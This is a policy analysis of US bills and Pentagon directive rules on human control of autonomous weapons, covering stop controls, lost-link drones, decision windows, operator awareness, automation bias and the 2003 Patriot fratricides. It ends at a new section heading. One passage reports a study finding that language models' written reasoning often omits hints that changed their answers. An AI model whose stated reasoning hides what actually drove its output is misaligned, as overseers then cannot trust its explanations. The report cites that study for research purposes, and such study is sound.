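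The bill's two qualifications weaken the duty. "To the maximum extent practicable" at least suggests that the department should try, and should be able to explain why it could not do more. "When appropriate given system design" weakens the duty more, because it makes the duty depend on the design it is supposed to govern. If a company builds a munition without a radio receiver, a remote stop control is hardly appropriate to that design, so the bill arguably no longer requires one.

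The phrase might have a narrower meaning and excuse only weapons that cannot receive orders because of where they operate, such as a torpedo deep under water. It would then not excuse weapons whose makers left out a receiver to save money. The bill does not make clear which reading is right.

The bill's certification clause confirms that Kelly does not expect intervention in every case. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester could certify a weapon that searches for targets without supervision, provided that it "allows for ultimate human responsibility". The tester could not certify such a weapon if the standard always required a person to supervise or stop it.

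The Coons–Reed bill keeps the directive's phrase on human judgment, and its clause on intervention has fewer qualifications than Kelly's. It requires human operators to "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways, and does not limit this to what is practicable. This turns the directive's ethical principle into a duty and gives people the ability to intervene. The clause does not require anyone to approve a normal engagement, so a weapon can fire by itself as long as an operator can still intervene. The bill's exceptions for supervised interceptors, and for some weapons that nobody continuously monitors, remove part of this protection.

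Schiff's bill uses the strongest wording. For each engagement or class of engagements, a designated commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", and the system's design must require this rather than allow it. The system may not widen its own limits on targets, area, time or context without explicit human authorisation.

The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. For a munition that a platoon carries in a rucksack, that could be a general several hundred kilometres away. Such an officer can control a "class of engagements" only by setting rules in advance. The most demanding phrase in any of the bills may therefore apply to the person least able to act during an attack. The drafters may have meant the most senior officer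 present, but the definition does not read that way.

Even Gillibrand's bill, the strictest of the four, treats human judgment as compatible with autonomous fire. The Secretary could ask Congress for a joint resolution authorising a named weapon outside the permitted categories for named missions. The request would have to describe the levels of judgment that humans will exercise, "even if the system operates autonomously during the engagement phase". For supervised guns, the Secretary would have to certify that operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

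| Standard | When the human must act | On what | Can a weapon that fires without a further human act meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | During the attack, or just before it if the law requires authorisation | A particular engagement | Yes, if the law requires only a means of stopping it; no, if a person must authorise each engagement |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (the directive and Coons–Reed) | At any stage from planning to firing | The use of force as a whole | Yes |
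| Meaningful human control (treaty proposals) | Throughout the weapon's life, including its use | The weapon and its effects | Disputed |
| Ultimate human responsibility (Kelly) | During the mission, where practicable and appropriate to the design | The weapon's operation and its use of force | Yes, and some weapons could do so without supervision |
| A designated commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" (Schiff) | Before an engagement or class of engagements, and again before the weapon exceeds its limits | Targets, area, time and context | Yes, but an uncrewed weapon that has lost its link could not choose new targets |

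### When the drone loses its link

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it lost communications, did not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had selected. If an attack drone lost its radio link after its operator had marked a lorry, it could finish its attack on that lorry but could not search for a new one. Testers could easily check this by cutting the signal and watching the drone. The rule did not cover weapons that the department had approved as autonomous.

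The 2023 version drops that sentence. Its glossary lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the possible causes of a failure, and designers must reduce the chance and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels. The change may make little practical difference. A drone designed to find new targets when its radio fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval, as it probably would have under the 2012 text. But officials now have to judge what level of risk is acceptable instead of applying a plain design rule.

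The directive's general limits still apply. Weapons must complete engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot obtain input, so it must stop, but only when it can no longer stay within its limits. If its commander approved an hour's search of a twenty-kilometre box, it may search for the full hour without contact. The senior review limits targets, which this rule does not mention, because each approval covers particular "intended target sets" and a substantial change requires a new approval.

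The bills copy this sentence but change its requirements. The directive requires a weapon both to be designed to keep to its time and area limits and to stop or request input if it cannot. The Coons–Reed bill joins these duties with "or", so the weapon must be designed to keep to its limits or, if it is not designed that way, must stop or request input. Read literally, a weapon designed to keep to its limits would not need a function that ends the attack when something goes wrong. Schiff's bill keeps both duties, adds a designated set of potential targets, and requires the weapon to stop until its operator and commander have evaluated the problem.

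Schiff would also restore the lost-link rule and widen it to cover autonomous as well as semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, whether or not they use AI. After losing contact, such a weapon could not select and engage individual targets, specific groups, or general classes or types of target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The natural reading is that a drone may then hit only the lorry its operator marked. But because the rule mentions classes and types, a department lawyer could argue that an operator who chose "lorries of this model" before take-off has already selected the type, so the drone may attack any of them. The counter-argument is that each lorry is also an individual target, which no operator had selected.

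Another gap concerns weapons built without a communications link. The clause applies "in the event of degraded or lost communications", and a contractor's lawyers would probably argue that a munition without a radio has no communications to lose. A court might well reject that argument as too clever, but courts seldom see such cases. The weapon would still need to keep to its designated time, area and targets.

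Kelly's bill calls for fail-safe mechanisms to "enable manual control" when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed, meaning deceived by false signals. A ship's crew can take over a gun by hand, but jamming a distant drone cuts the link needed to control it manually. A second radio on another frequency might help, or a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it, but either adds weight and cost. If neither is practicable or appropriate to the design, the bill does not forbid the drone from choosing a new target.

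None of these rules on lost links requires the drone to call off its attack on the lorry that its operator marked. Suppose a bus full of civilians stops beside the lorry a minute after the link fails. The drone can attack without breaching Schiff's lost-link clause, because a human selected the target and the clause does not ensure that anyone can change that choice. Schiff would also require a commander's review before actions "likely to result in unintended engagement", but the drone would have to detect the danger by itself.

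### The close-in gun and the five-second proposal

Legislators have been careful not to outlaw guns that defend ships. Kelly's bill says that it does not prohibit weapons designed to intercept incoming threats if human supervision remains part of the operational design. The directive and the other bills have their own exemptions or conditions. Schiff's bill would exempt supervised local defence from senior review unless the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. An AI-guided gun on a ship moored in a city would therefore need a review of whether it can distinguish military targets from civilians.

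The bills do not specify how much time the supervisor must have. Schiff's bill comes closest, since it provides that tests "may include" whether operators get enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimally effective picture of a situation, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that extra time then brings diminishing returns. It describes five seconds as a conservative minimum, not the ideal.

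The evidence for the five-second figure is fairly thin. One of the two studies the group cites is a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car, but drivers see familiar objects that nobody is trying to disguise. The other concerns tools for telling friend from foe in combat. The group also writes that the distinction between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, and by that measure five seconds is too short.

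A five-second window is a bigger problem for a ship's gun. A missile flying at 900 metres a second and detected at 5 kilometres arrives in 5,000 ÷ 900, or about 5.6 seconds. When the window ends, the missile is 500 metres away and about 0.6 seconds from the ship. If the gun fires then and its rounds travel at 1,100 metres a second, the first could meet the missile a quarter of a second later, about 275 metres from the ship, provided the gun was already aimed at exactly the right point. The gun would have almost no time to correct its aim, and wreckage moving at that speed could still hit the ship.

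The five-second wait can be harmless or fatal, depending on the missile's speed and how far away the ship detects it. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second takes 16.7 seconds to cover the same five kilometres, so 11.7 seconds remain after the wait. The missile is then still 3.5 kilometres away, probably too far for the gun to hit, so the crew loses no useful firing time. If the ship detects the 900-metre-a-second missile at 20 kilometres, the crew has about 22 seconds and can easily spare five.

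The proposal deals with this by excluding time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion would cover the close-in gun and probably the Patriot, even though accidents with the Patriot are the group's main historical evidence that operators need more time. Commanders could also waive the window for other missions where necessary, with notice to Congress. Congress could write a narrower exclusion that depends on the attack rather than the type of weapon. The gun could then fire at once at the fast missile, but would have to wait before firing at a slow drone that needs 50 seconds to fly the last two kilometres.

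The window would mainly govern weapons that search for targets, such as loitering munitions and attack drones. A five-second delay matters little for these weapons. A lorry driving at 15 metres a second moves 75 metres in that time, and a munition that can circle for an hour can usually wait.

But a delay is useful only if a person can intervene during it. A drone with no link could find a lorry, wait five seconds and attack, and it would still have complied with the rule. If the window means that a person must be able to veto the attack, the drone needs a working link for every attack, and the rule would be at least as strict as Schiff's lost-link clause. The group also says that the window would make semi-autonomous operation the legal baseline, which suggests that a person must approve each attack. Congress would have to choose between these versions, because a weapon that fires when nobody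 responds within five seconds is still autonomous. Under either version, commanders would be most likely to ask for waivers where the enemy is jamming their radios.

A minimum time for each engagement also does not limit how many engagements one person handles. If ten munitions find targets in the same five seconds, a single operator has half a second for each. Even much longer windows can fail. The Lieber Institute describes reports from Gaza, which the Israeli military disputes, that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender and frequently did little more than rubber-stamp it. That is four times the proposed minimum, and a human approved every strike. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that operators need training and a display showing the basis for a recommendation, as well as time.

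### Whether control in planning and design is enough

If a human has little time to act during an attack, perhaps the important decisions should be made beforehand. The United States makes a version of this argument. Commanders set the limits of a mission, legal advisers review the weapon before use, and operators intervene when required, so people remain accountable throughout. The law of armed conflict already requires human judgment about who is a lawful target and how much civilian harm is acceptable. On this view, a separate rule requiring that someone be able to stop the weapon in flight adds little, and could handicap forces whose enemies ignore it.

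Much of the support for this argument comes from ordinary weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, and McFarland points out that armed forces cannot guide every missile in flight and may leave mines in place for a long time without direct supervision. A commander who sends a munition to spend ten minutes searching an empty stretch of desert for a type of radar that only the enemy's army uses has arguably made every decision that matters. A live operator might even make the attack worse by misreading poor video, and the communications link gives the enemy something to jam or trace.

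McFarland replies that the law obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, and those who conduct it to take constant care to minimise civilian harm. They must therefore keep the practical ability to do so. For that, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon "as required by changing circumstances". Planning can provide much of both at launch, but it does not enable them to respond to what happens afterwards.

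How much this matters depends largely on time. A bus at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres during a rocket's 30-second flight, and a planner can check for traffic within that distance of the target. During an hour's search by a loitering munition, the bus could arrive from 60 kilometres away, and no planner can account for every vehicle within that distance. Limits on time and area therefore partly substitute for a stop control, because they reduce how much can change while nobody can act. This is the best argument for the directive's limits, but they are weak because the directive sets no maximum, and an hour may be consistent with the commander's intentions.

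Designers can also try to anticipate changes, for example by programming the munition to abandon an attack if it detects people nearby, but that would help only with the changes they foresaw. McFarland notes that automated systems tend to fail when they meet challenges their developers did not plan for, and warns of a "runaway failure" if no person can intervene. The safeguard may also rely on the same faulty software whose errors it is meant to catch. If that software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, a rule against attacking buses will not stop the attack.

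McFarland treats human intervention as a way of managing risk and does not conclude that every weapon needs an abort button. On this view, the amount of intervention needed rises with the chance that the weapon will do something unlawful and the harm that would follow. A gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea for a few seconds may need very little intervention once the captain has decided to switch it on. A munition that searches farmland for an hour needs much more, or else must be limited to a much smaller area and a shorter flight.

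This approach shares a weakness with the directive. McFarland acknowledges that the necessary capacity for intervention is hard to quantify, and an "unacceptable" increase in risk is no easier to measure than an "appropriate" level of judgment. But the approach gives reviewers something more definite to examine, namely what could change after launch, how soon anyone would notice, and what they could then do about it. A working link is not enough, because an operator who cannot tell that the munition has mistaken a bus for a launcher has no reason to stop it.

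## What the operator must know about the system's behaviour

Operator awareness is what the operator knows about a system's state, limits and likely behaviour while the system is in use. The US bills of 2026 treat it as a separate duty, alongside the power to stop an engagement. Directive 3000.09 has had rules on interfaces and training since 2012.

"Understanding the system" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a soldier supervises a loitering munition that is searching farmland for mobile air-defence radars. The soldier may know how the munition works in general, which is that it compares the camera image with patterns it has learned and dives when the match is close enough. The soldier may know its present state, for example that dust has covered half the lens or that the picture on the screen is four seconds old. The soldier may know why the software picked this particular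 vehicle. The soldier may also know which mistakes the munition tends to make, such as confusing radars with lorries that carry ladders.

An operator can easily have only part of this knowledge, because it comes from different sources. A training course can explain how the munition works, but only a display can show what it is doing now. Knowledge of its typical mistakes has to come from testers and other units, and unless someone passes it on, a soldier may read every status light correctly and still not know about those mistakes.

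### What the clauses require

The best-known clause, in Kelly's bill, requires a weapon to provide "sufficient information regarding weapon system status and decision logic" for operators to understand, oversee and control its behaviour. This covers the weapon's present state and, on most readings, why it selects a target. The clause applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", but it lacks the qualifier "when appropriate given system design", which weakens the neighbouring clauses on supervision and intervention. A company therefore could not escape the duty merely by choosing an opaque design, though it could still argue that explaining the design is not practicable.

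The bill's definition of ultimate human responsibility is less demanding. It refers to understanding the weapon's "operational context", which might mean the terrain, the mission and the people nearby rather than the software.

Schiff's bill is more precise about the weapon's present state. It would require that operators get feedback in real time or near-real time, including on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". If dust covered the lens, for example, the screen would have to warn that the image was poor as well as report a match. The interface would also have to distinguish the actions the operator has to perform from those the weapon will perform. That rule addresses the kind of confusion over ready status that led to the second Patriot accident of 2003.

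Schiff's wording on explaining the system's choices is looser than it first appears. The technology must be explainable "to the greatest extent possible" by relevant personnel with the necessary clearance. An engineer at a test range who could explain the technology would probably satisfy that, even if the soldier with the munition did not know why it had selected a lorry as its target.

Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and that give transparent feedback on system status. The services must also provide training and doctrine from which operators and commanders can understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, and must review this material periodically. Of these terms, "limitations" comes closest to covering typical mistakes. Schiff's bill keeps the term and makes the review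 quarterly. Because of a drafting slip in its design clause, the bill, read literally, requires operators and commanders to conduct the review, whereas the directive has them use the material. The bill's definition of a designated commander could make a general responsible for this review.

The framework in the Senate committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), combines these approaches. Section 1647 repeats Kelly's "decision logic" clause almost word for word and makes the Pentagon's chief weapons tester responsible for seeing that training is adequate and interfaces are understandable. The section also covers AI tools that help validate a target or support the decision to engage it, so an analyst who receives a list of suggested targets would be entitled to some account of how the software produced it.

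Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision under which the Pentagon would write or revise its own guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force. The Arms Control Association found the House text less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. Under the House provision, the Pentagon would still decide what an operator must know.

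### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Operators might read in a manual that a classifier is "95% accurate". Suppose it catches 95% of hostile contacts (objects on a sensor screen) and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and an operator watches 100 contacts, of which 2 are hostile.

The software will flag, on average, 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 of the hostile contacts and 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 of the harmless ones. Of these 6.8 flagged contacts, only 1.9, or about 28%, are hostile. A flagged contact is therefore more than twice as likely to be harmless as hostile, but an operator who has read "95% accurate" will naturally take a flag to mean that the contact is almost certainly an enemy.

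The stated 95% accuracy is correct across all contacts, but so many of them are harmless that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be 98% accurate on the same contacts.

The chance that a flag is correct depends on the proportion of contacts that are hostile. If 20 of the 100 are hostile, the software flags 19 of them and 4 of the other 80, so about 83% of its flags are correct. A flag has a 95% chance of being correct only when half of all contacts are hostile. Test ranges often have plenty of targets, because a test with two enemy vehicles in a hundred is slow and expensive. Testers can therefore measure the classifier honestly and still give operators a figure that misleads them in the field.

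If 2 in 100 contacts are hostile, the maker would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.2% for nine in ten flags to be correct. A second sensor can also help. If it has the first sensor's current error rates and errs independently, a contact that both sensors flag has about an 88% chance of being hostile. But if both sensors mistake ladders for radar antennas, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a contact is hostile.

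An operator needs to know roughly how many enemies to expect in the area and how often the software raises a false alarm there. The false-alarm rate has to come from tests in similar conditions. A screen could show "in tests over farmland, about 3 in 10 such alerts were hostile", which is much more useful than "95% accurate". LawAI notes that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standardised framework for assessing the AI models it uses. That framework could produce the necessary error rates, but someone would still have to put them into manuals and displays.

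### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot is an air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and it can identify and engage targets with very little human input. On 23 March, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these accidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting his aircraft, damaging the radar but killing no one.

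The British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that in the first accident the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system had classified the Tornado as one because of its flight path. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

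A minute is twelve times the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. The crew also knew what state the system was in and, in a sense, the reason for the attack, which was that the contact met the criteria for a missile. But they had no reason to doubt those criteria. The inquiry found that the criteria were too general because they were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

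The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the units engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 American and allied Patriot units in the area had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The problem is the same as in the example of the 100 contacts, but with many more contacts and a much smaller proportion of enemies.

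John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents for the US Army and later wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), found that earlier tests had already revealed problems with misclassified tracks. That information did not reach operators' training or procedures, and a better screen would not have solved this.

The Tornado's identification equipment may also have failed, and the battery lacked proper communications with its headquarters, so better-informed operators might still have fired. But the accidents are strong evidence that a crew with time to decide, a clear display and the authority to refuse can still approve the machine's mistake.

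The Senate committee's framework would probably not have applied to these crews. Section 1647 exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks from its main policy and duties. The chief tester's duties on training and interfaces cover only systems subject to that policy. A Patriot battery defending itself against missiles fits the exemption, so only the directive's rules on training and interfaces would cover it. Congress had good reason not to slow missile defence, but a duty to tell crews about known false alarms would not delay an engagement.

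### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both in students doing a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid and some with only the ordinary instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

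In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot.

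This result is a problem for a law that requires "training" without specifying how much, because a two-hour introduction to AI might make a wary soldier overconfident. The respondents were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to a crew that has trained on one weapon for months. It is still a good reason to measure how a course changes operators' decisions instead of counting the hours they attend.

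*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes an experiment closer to an actual strike. More than 500 participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images without its mark, decided whether it showed an enemy, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Their answers were right about 70% of the time before the robot responded and only about half the time afterwards.

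The task was deliberately hard, and people who are unsure of their own memory have some reason to listen to advice. No lives were at stake, either. But the participants had seen the evidence themselves and had already made a decision, whereas many real operators see the machine's recommendation first. Warning participants that the system "may make errors" had little effect.

Experiencing an automated aid's failures in training seems to prepare operators better than warnings do. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, found that participants who experienced an aid's mistakes while learning to run a simulated industrial process later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not remove the risk of following a false diagnosis. The experiment had only 24 participants and did not involve weapons. But it fits the British inquiry's finding on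 the Tornado that the crew had practised recognising threats and had little practice with false alarms.

### Whether a machine can show its "decision logic"

The decision logic of an older ship's gun is fairly easy to describe. The gun fires if an object approaches above a certain speed, on a certain heading and within a certain range. An engineer can print these rules, and an instructor can teach them in an afternoon.

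A learned classifier has no such list. It is a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the classifier's answers fit the training examples. Engineers can describe how they trained it and what it does with an image at each step, but that description does not give a reason for an answer, such as "it has a radar dish on the roof". Designers therefore add a separate explanation, often a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result.

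These heat maps can be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scrambled the numbers inside an image classifier, which destroyed what it had learned, and compared the heat maps from before and after. Some methods produced nearly the same map both times. Such a map mostly traces the edges of objects in the picture, so it may outline a lorry's ladder without showing the operator whether the ladder affected the decision. Other methods passed the test, so a rule could at least exclude those that fail.

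Software that explains its conclusions in words has a different weakness. A fluent paragraph about why a vehicle is a launcher is not, by itself, evidence of how the software reached that conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to questions for language models and looked for cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

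Even an accurate explanation may not improve the operator's decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing only how confident the AI was. A soldier under pressure might well react the same way, since an explanation can make a doubtful target look as though someone has already checked it.

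Commanders rely on human experts who, like autonomous weapons, can't fully explain their judgments. A sonar operator, for example, may recognise a submarine by its sound without being able to say how. Commanders rely on that judgment because the operator has a track record and they have some idea when the operator is likely to be wrong. This comparison supports giving crews a weapon's test record and examples of its failures, but it doesn't justify accepting any explanation the weapon can generate.

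Whether a weapon that uses machine learning can meet the clause in Kelly's bill depends on how broadly lawyers read "decision logic". On a narrow reading, the term means the rules around the classifier, such as which types of target the munition searches for, the confidence score required before it dives, where it may search and what makes it break off. Manufacturers can already provide this information. On a broader reading, the operator must learn why the software identified a particular lorry as a radar, and no current method explains this reliably enough to serve as a legal guarantee.

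The purpose of the clause favours something between the two. Operators need enough information to "understand, oversee, and exercise functional control", so the information must let them tell when to stop the weapon. They could do that without a true account of the classifier's inner workings if they could predict its mistakes well enough. An explanation that left them unable to predict those mistakes would be inadequate, however detailed it was.

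### What a testable rule would contain

An inspector could not check compliance with "sufficient information" or "readily understandable" until a subordinate rule listed what the screen must show. For the loitering munition, the list might include its operating mode, the age and quality of the image, the type of target it has provisionally identified, and how often that kind of alert proved correct in comparable tests. The list should probably be short, because a crew that has to read twenty figures before each attack will ignore most of them.

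The rule would also need to set a maximum delay for the picture, because "near-real time" could describe a delay of either one second or five. Suppose a munition starts its final dive 600 metres from the target and flies at 60 metres a second, so it hits after 10 seconds. The operator takes five seconds to notice a mistake, and the order to abort takes one second to arrive. If the picture is one second old, the order arrives three seconds before impact and stops the attack, but if the picture is five seconds old, the order arrives a second too late.

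Proficiency is harder to define, but examiners could test whether operators approve and reject the right alerts. They might show an operator 40 recorded alerts, of which 11 were hostile, as in the example above. An operator who approved everything would attack 29 harmless vehicles. The rule could require the operator to approve at least 10 of the 11 and reject at least 27 of the 29, within the time available in combat. These pass marks are only illustrative and officers could dispute them, but it would be clear whether a crew had met them. If most trained crews failed, the fault would probably lie with the display or the classifier, and the weapon should not enter service on the assumption that humans will catch its errors.

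Software updates need their own rule, because an update can change a weapon's behaviour without changing anything on the screen. Suppose a new version of the classifier flags 98% of hostile contacts instead of 95%, but also wrongly flags 10% of the others instead of 5%. If 2 in every 100 contacts are hostile, the new version raises about 12 alerts per 100 contacts, and only one in six is correct, compared with more than one in four before. The maker can truthfully advertise better detection, but an operator who trusts alerts as much as before will attack more harmless contacts.

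Kelly's bill calls for "continuous retraining tied to software updates and system changes" but sets no threshold, so it might require a course after every minor repair to the code. It would be more workable to require retraining after a measured change in what the weapon flags or misses. The quarterly review in Schiff's bill is easier to check but could come too late. If the maker updates the software every two weeks, six versions may reach the crew between reviews. Section 1647 requires testers to examine changes to a weapon after its first operational tests, but omits Kelly's retraining clause. The testers might therefore learn of a new weakness before the operators do, as happened with the Patriot.

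Published military standards cover parts of this. The Pentagon's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, sets detailed requirements for displays and controls, and its 1999 edition includes maximum response times, such as two seconds for an error message. MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, puts software that displays safety-critical information that an operator must act on immediately in the second-highest of five control categories, which calls for more rigorous checks. It also treats a delay as a possible cause of an accident. Neither standard specifies how much an operator must know about a classifier's errors.

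Some training standards are public. An Army field manual, FM 3-01.86, sets out the gunnery drills through which Patriot crews qualify, and the Air Force publishes the criteria for grading crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted attack aircraft. These examples show that a service can publish a proficiency standard without revealing its tactics. For autonomous loitering munitions, there appears to be no public standard that sets a pass mark for recognising the system's mistakes or specifies when operators must retrain after an update. Classified or restricted manuals may do so, but outsiders can't check them.

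| What the operator knows | Main clauses | What a subordinate rule must add | Public US standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | Training rules in Directive 3000.09 and all three Senate texts | Course content, a test and a pass mark | For some older weapons, such as the Patriot |
| What state it is in now | Status information (Kelly and section 1647); feedback on data quality (Schiff); transparent feedback (the directive) | Items on the display and the maximum delay | Partly, in MIL-STD-1472 |
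| Why it proposes or attacks this target | "Decision logic" (Kelly and section 1647); explainability (Schiff) | Which explanations count, and proof that they improve decisions | None apparent |
| Where it is likely to fail | "Limitations" of the system's autonomy (the directive, Schiff and section 1647) | Error rates for each environment, practice with failures, and retraining after changes | None apparent |

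Kelly's bill would fill some of these gaps. It would give the chief weapons tester 18 months to publish standards for AI components in autonomous weapons. The standards would include benchmarks for "human-machine team performance" and be unclassified as far as practicable. Section 1647 omits the deadline and the duty to publish, but it creates a working group that would issue safety standards. The testing office may struggle to take on more work, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

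Operators are an easier source of information. Both Kelly's bill and section 1647 would let them report doubts about a weapon's reliability or interface without fear of reprisal. If three units report that a munition keeps targeting lorries with ladders, the next crew could learn about it within days, provided that someone with the authority to change the training reads the reports.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

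Operators can reject a machine's recommendation only if they have some independent ability to judge the target, and that ability may fade if software does most of the targeting. Kelly's bill and section 1647 both require regular assessments of operators' skill in identifying targets, assessing threats and carrying out engagements manually. The stated purpose is to let crews fight when autonomous systems are unavailable or unreliable, but the same skills would also help them notice errors when a system appears to be working.

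Section 1649 of the committee's bill would require the Secretary of Defense to begin assessing by 1 August 2027 how AI affects essential military skills, including how quickly they disappear. The section comes from the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, proposed by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton. The assessment would identify jobs in which lost skills are hard to recover, and conditions that lead to overreliance, "miscalibrated confidence in system outputs" or reduced awareness of a situation.

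The section prescribes a reasonable research method. Researchers must measure people's performance before they use an AI system, during routine use and after the system is removed, and then record how long those people take to return to their earlier level. The researchers may use controlled experiments and realistic simulations. This could provide much better evidence than experiments with students, because the subjects would be military personnel doing their own jobs.

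The Kelly–Cotton bill also defines "degraded-mode operations" broadly enough to include AI systems that are only partly working or that an enemy has compromised. A crew can tell when its screen goes blank and switch to manual procedures, but if an enemy has subtly altered what the classifier recognises, the screen looks normal and the crew has to notice that the answers are wrong. An exercise in which instructors only turn the software off would not test whether a crew can notice this.

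Section 1649 requires research and recommendations but does not itself change training. If the President signed it in December 2026, the first report would be due a year later, possibly only four months after the assessment began. The long-term findings would be due by December 2029. By then, many units may have no one who learned the job without AI. The researchers need measurements from before people start using AI, so they would probably have to withhold the software from some recruits for a while.

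## Keeping to the rules of engagement and the law of war

An operator who understands an autonomous weapon and can stop it must also know when it may fire. The law of armed conflict sets the outer limits for every attack, and the rules of engagement, which apply to one country's forces, are usually narrower. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow both. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's framework would require the weapons themselves to comply with "international law, rules of engagement, the law of armed conflict", treaties and the Pentagon's own policy.

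### Who writes the rules of engagement

The US armed forces have standing rules of engagement, which deal mainly with self-defence. The commander of a combatant command can add rules for a region or a campaign, and lower commanders can usually tighten the rules for their own units. Under the standing rules, troops may use force against someone who commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent, which the published part of the rules defines as the threat of imminent force. Senior authorities can also declare a whole force hostile. Troops may then target its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for them to attack.

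Most rules of engagement for particular operations are secret, because an enemy who knew them could exploit them. If a warship may not fire on an unidentified boat until it comes within 500 metres, an attacker who has read the rule can gather ten boats at 600 metres. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a careful rule from a reckless one, so a citizen who reads that a weapon must follow the rules of engagement still doesn't know what it may attack.

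The law of armed conflict comes from treaties and custom, binds all sides, and cannot be changed by a general's order. Rules of engagement can change overnight. They cannot permit anything the law forbids, and they are often stricter. For example, a commander might put a bridge off limits, although it is a lawful target, because friendly troops will need it next week. A soldier who breaks the rules of engagement has disobeyed an order, while a serious breach of the law can be a war crime.

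Three principles of that law matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction means attacking only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to check their targets and spare civilians.

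### Rules written for people

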